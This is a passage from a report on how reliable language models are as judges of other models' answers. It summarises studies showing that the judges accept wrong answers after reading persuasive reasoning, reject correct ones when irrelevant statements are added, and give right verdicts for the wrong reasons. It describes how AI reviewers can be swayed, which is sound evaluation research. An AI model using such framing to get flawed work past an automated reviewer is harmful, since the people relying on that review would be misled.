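The reasoning led the weakest of these judges to accept most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues say that stronger judges were more selective and sometimes used the reasoning to find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but its d′ fell because it also rejected many more right answers. Its accuracy rose mainly because it rejected more answers overall in a test where over three-quarters were wrong. If half had been right, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%.

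Reasoning can persuade even strong judges. When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether judges are influenced by how smoothly the reasoning reads. On a set where 44.8% of the answers were right, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the statements came at the end, and 18.4% when they came at the beginning. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. The answers hadn't changed, so these judges were rejecting many correct ones because of the irrelevant statements.

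Since all these judges gave direct verdicts, the experiment doesn't show whether writing their own reasoning would have protected them. A cautious approach would be to have the judge work out and record its own answer before it sees anyone else's reasoning. For a problem like the matchbox cars, though, the judge would still have to read the solution carefully afterwards, because comparing answers wouldn't reveal that the solution's reasoning was circular.

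### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that rejects a flawed output may still name the wrong flaw, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did on science questions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. Each judge compared a sound answer with one containing a planted error, then gave a verdict and a brief reason. When the verdict was right, another model checked whether the reason identified the error.

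On 245 hard items, the share of correct verdicts that came with a good reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking means little because the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, runs from 11% to 78%. The checking model was slightly too strict. It agreed with a human on 92% of 120 sampled reasons, and all its mistakes were rejections of good ones.

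Li and colleagues also estimated how often a judge got both the verdict and the reason right, which is a more useful measure for someone who has to act on the review. GPT-4o-mini got both right about 20% of the time because it seldom reached the right verdict on these items, though 75% of its right verdicts came with good reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right about 77% of the time.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors a judge will miss. On a separate set of 139 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, at 76%, but it chose the sound answer only 37% of the time, worse than guessing, when the flawed answer left out an important qualification. Llama-3.3-70B did better on these omissions (57%) despite a lower overall score. There were only 30 such items, so the difference between the two judges is uncertain, but judges also had trouble with omissions in the studies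 by Park and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues.

A judge may name the right error in its explanation but have reached its verdict for some other reason. This matters to a developer who reads the explanations to predict which errors the judge will catch next time.
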